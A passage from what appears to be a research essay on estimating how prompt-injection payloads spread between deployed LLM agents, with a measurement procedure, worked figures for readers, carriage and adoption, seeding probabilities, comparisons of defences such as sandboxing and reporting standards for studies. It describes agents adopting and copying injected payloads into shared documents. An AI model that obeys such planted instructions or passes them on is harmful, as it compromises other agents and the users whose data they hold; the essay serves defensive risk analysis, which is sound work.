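To keep track of these assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. They assume that any unmarked mechanism works the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, the laboratory experiment contributes nothing. A company using exactly the harness and model that the laboratory tested might reasonably mark the contacts and the mix of tasks but leave the response to a given text unmarked.

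The formula can be used to transfer the rate of adoption after one exposure, but not a whole infection ratio, because in an outbreak one agent's infection changes what the others read.

### A procedure for one deployment

1. Name the deployment: its base models and providers, harness version, system prompts, permissions and safeguards. Name the payload of concern too, since R for a brand preference says little about R for a request to delete files.
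2. Count readers from the logs. For each document, record how many different agents opened it and when. This needs no payload, so the operator can do it on the live system.
3. Build an isolated copy of the deployment and measure carriage and adoption there, with the usual safeguards on and a payload tuned against them.
4. Multiply the three parts, using a range for each.
5. Predict how many agents a seed will infect at hops 1 and 2 in the isolated copy, then run it. If the counts fall outside the predicted range, find out which part was wrong before relying on the estimate.
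6. Monitor the live system, and repeat the measurements after a change to the model, the harness or the way people share documents.

The order follows the staged testing in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which goes from simulations to an isolated test, a limited pilot and then monitored deployment. The guide warns that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the full system, which can hide problems. A pilot also has fewer readers than the full deployment, so little spread in a pilot is weak evidence that R is below 1.

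### A worked example

Suppose the operator of the 200 assistants measures a carriage of 0.4 and an adoption rate of 0.7, close to the values for Luna in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. R reaches 1 when each infected agent has about 3.6 readers, or 1/(0.4 × 0.7). If safeguards cut the adoption rate to 0.05, the threshold rises to 50 readers. A team with 10 readers per infected agent would have an R of 2.8 without the safeguards and 0.2 with them.

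The operator doesn't know any of these inputs exactly. The table shows a plausible range for each without the extra safeguards, and the resulting R when the other two stay at their central values. The three central values are 5 readers, 0.4 and 0.7.

| Input | Range | R |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 2 to 15 | 0.56 to 4.2 |
| Carriage | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.05 to 1.75 |
| Adoption of a tuned payload | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
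| Adoption of any payload, tuned or not | 0.03 to 0.8 | 0.06 to 1.6 |

With a tuned payload, the lowest values of the three inputs give an R of 0.3 and the highest give 6. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so it's better to draw each one at random from its range many times. If the draws are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the resulting R values lie between about 0.5 and 3.5, and 65% are above 1. That 65% reflects the operator's uncertainty about R, not the chance of an outbreak.

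The number of readers accounts for nearly 90% of the variance in these draws (again on a logarithmic scale), so a few weeks of logs might narrow the estimate a lot, while thousands more adoption trials would barely narrow it.

The last row changes this if the operator doesn't specify the kind of payload, because adoption then becomes the most uncertain input. The row's low end is about the average success rate of injections in OpenAI's own tests of Luna. A determined attacker and a stray instruction on a web page need separate estimates, because an average would hide the difference between them.

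*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests the simpler correction of multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when there is less reason to trust the simulation. Applying the factor to R as a whole would hide which input is uncertain, and applying it to the adoption rate can give impossible values, since doubling a rate of 0.7 gives 1.4. A safety factor makes more sense for the number of readers, but even then the right correction may be downwards. *AgentWorm* predicts slower spread in real channels, where other messages dilute the payload and people may step in.

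### Seeding

R describes what follows a first infection but not how often first infections happen. Wu and colleagues model the two separately. If each task has a probability p of producing a seed and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one seed in M tasks is:

P(at least one seed) = 1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose the 200 assistants each do 25 tasks a day and p is 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one seed is about 5% on any one day and 63% over 20 working days. In a year of 250 working days, the operator should expect 12.5 seeds, whatever R is.

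Now suppose that some of the assistants are administrators with access to backups, and that an infected agent of either kind infects 0.4 ordinary assistants and 0.05 administrators on average. R is then 0.45, so outbreaks die out. Wu and colleagues give the expected total for several types of agent as:

Expected infections = 1ᵀ(I − K)⁻¹v

K is the next-generation matrix, I is the identity matrix, v lists the seeds by type, and multiplying by 1ᵀ adds the results across types. With one seed among the ordinary assistants, the formula gives 1.82 infections, 0.09 of them in administrators. Over the year, 12.5 such seeds lead to about 23 infections, roughly one of them in an administrator.

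That one infection could do more damage than all the others. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, an agent can't erase data its harness gives it no way to reach, so harm depends more on permissions than on the number infected. Stopping all spread would protect the administrators here but still leave 12.5 infected assistants a year, while halving p would halve both figures.

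Real seeds will probably cluster. Wu and colleagues note that shared prompts and model versions can make failures coincide, and an attacker might send one payload to many agents on the same day. Clustering could make the worst day much worse without changing the expected number per year.

A laboratory can seldom measure a p this small. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, so the operator will usually have to rely on monitoring.

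### What a laboratory figure can support

Research on simulated societies offers some guidance, although its language models stand in for people. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts such simulations for exploring hypotheses if the pattern holds under new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different model, and if evidence could prove it wrong. Prediction has to meet a higher standard. Simulations of contagion between AI agents have an advantage because the simulated agents are the same kind of system as the deployed ones, but their users, documents and contacts are still invented. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should state and test their assumptions about interaction and exposure to information, rather than rely only on a match between overall results.

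Comparing base models is one of the safer uses of measured rates. If two models would have the same number of readers, that number cancels out, and the ratio of their R values depends only on carriage and adoption. Carriage times adoption is about 0.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.29 for Luna, so DeepSeek's R should be about three times as high. In the 30-assistant simulations, however, the early R values were 1.59 and 1.32, a ratio of only about 1.2. Chance may explain part of the difference between the expected and simulated ratios, but infected agents in a small population also compete for the same clean readers, which lowers R most for the more infectious model. Carriage and adoption rates are therefore a better basis for comparison than R from a small simulation, provided that the search for a payload was equally thorough for both models.

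Laboratory figures can also help an operator rank defences, if they measure onward spread and not just overall success. In *AgentWorm*, restricting which commands an agent could run and isolating its tools in a sandbox each cut the overall success rate to zero. But with restricted commands, the payload still entered the configuration file in 75% of trials and went out to others in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without a defence. The sandbox reduced both figures to zero.

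A third use is finding the step where chains usually break. When assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to copy the payload without an outside server, most failures occurred because they left it out of new documents. A defence that only looks for garbled or reworded copies would add little there.

Forecasting how often outbreaks will happen requires a seeding rate, which these experiments don't measure. The final size of an outbreak is about as hard to forecast. For Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the share of assistants infected ranged from none to all between individual workflows with the same level of activity. Since the average predicts so little about another workflow from the same designers, it can't be used to predict how many of a particular company's 200 assistants would be infected.

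### What studies need to report

The most useful thing a study could publish is a table with one row for every read. Each row would give the reader, the author, the time, whether the text carried the payload, and whether the reader was infected before and after. Other researchers could then calculate all three parts of R and reweight them for another workplace. Studies should also report:

- the test for infection, with separate counts of refusals, timeouts and provider errors
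- the model version, provider, system prompt, harness version, permissions and safeguards
- how much searching went into the payload, and the adoption rate of an untuned one
- carriage and adoption by task, by hop and by number of earlier exposures
- the full distribution of readers per infected agent, and how the researchers chose the network
- how long agents and documents stayed infectious, and what ended each infection
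- the number of clean tasks and spontaneous failures
- every run that died out
- network boundaries and shared writable storage, with the results of marker tests for unintended paths
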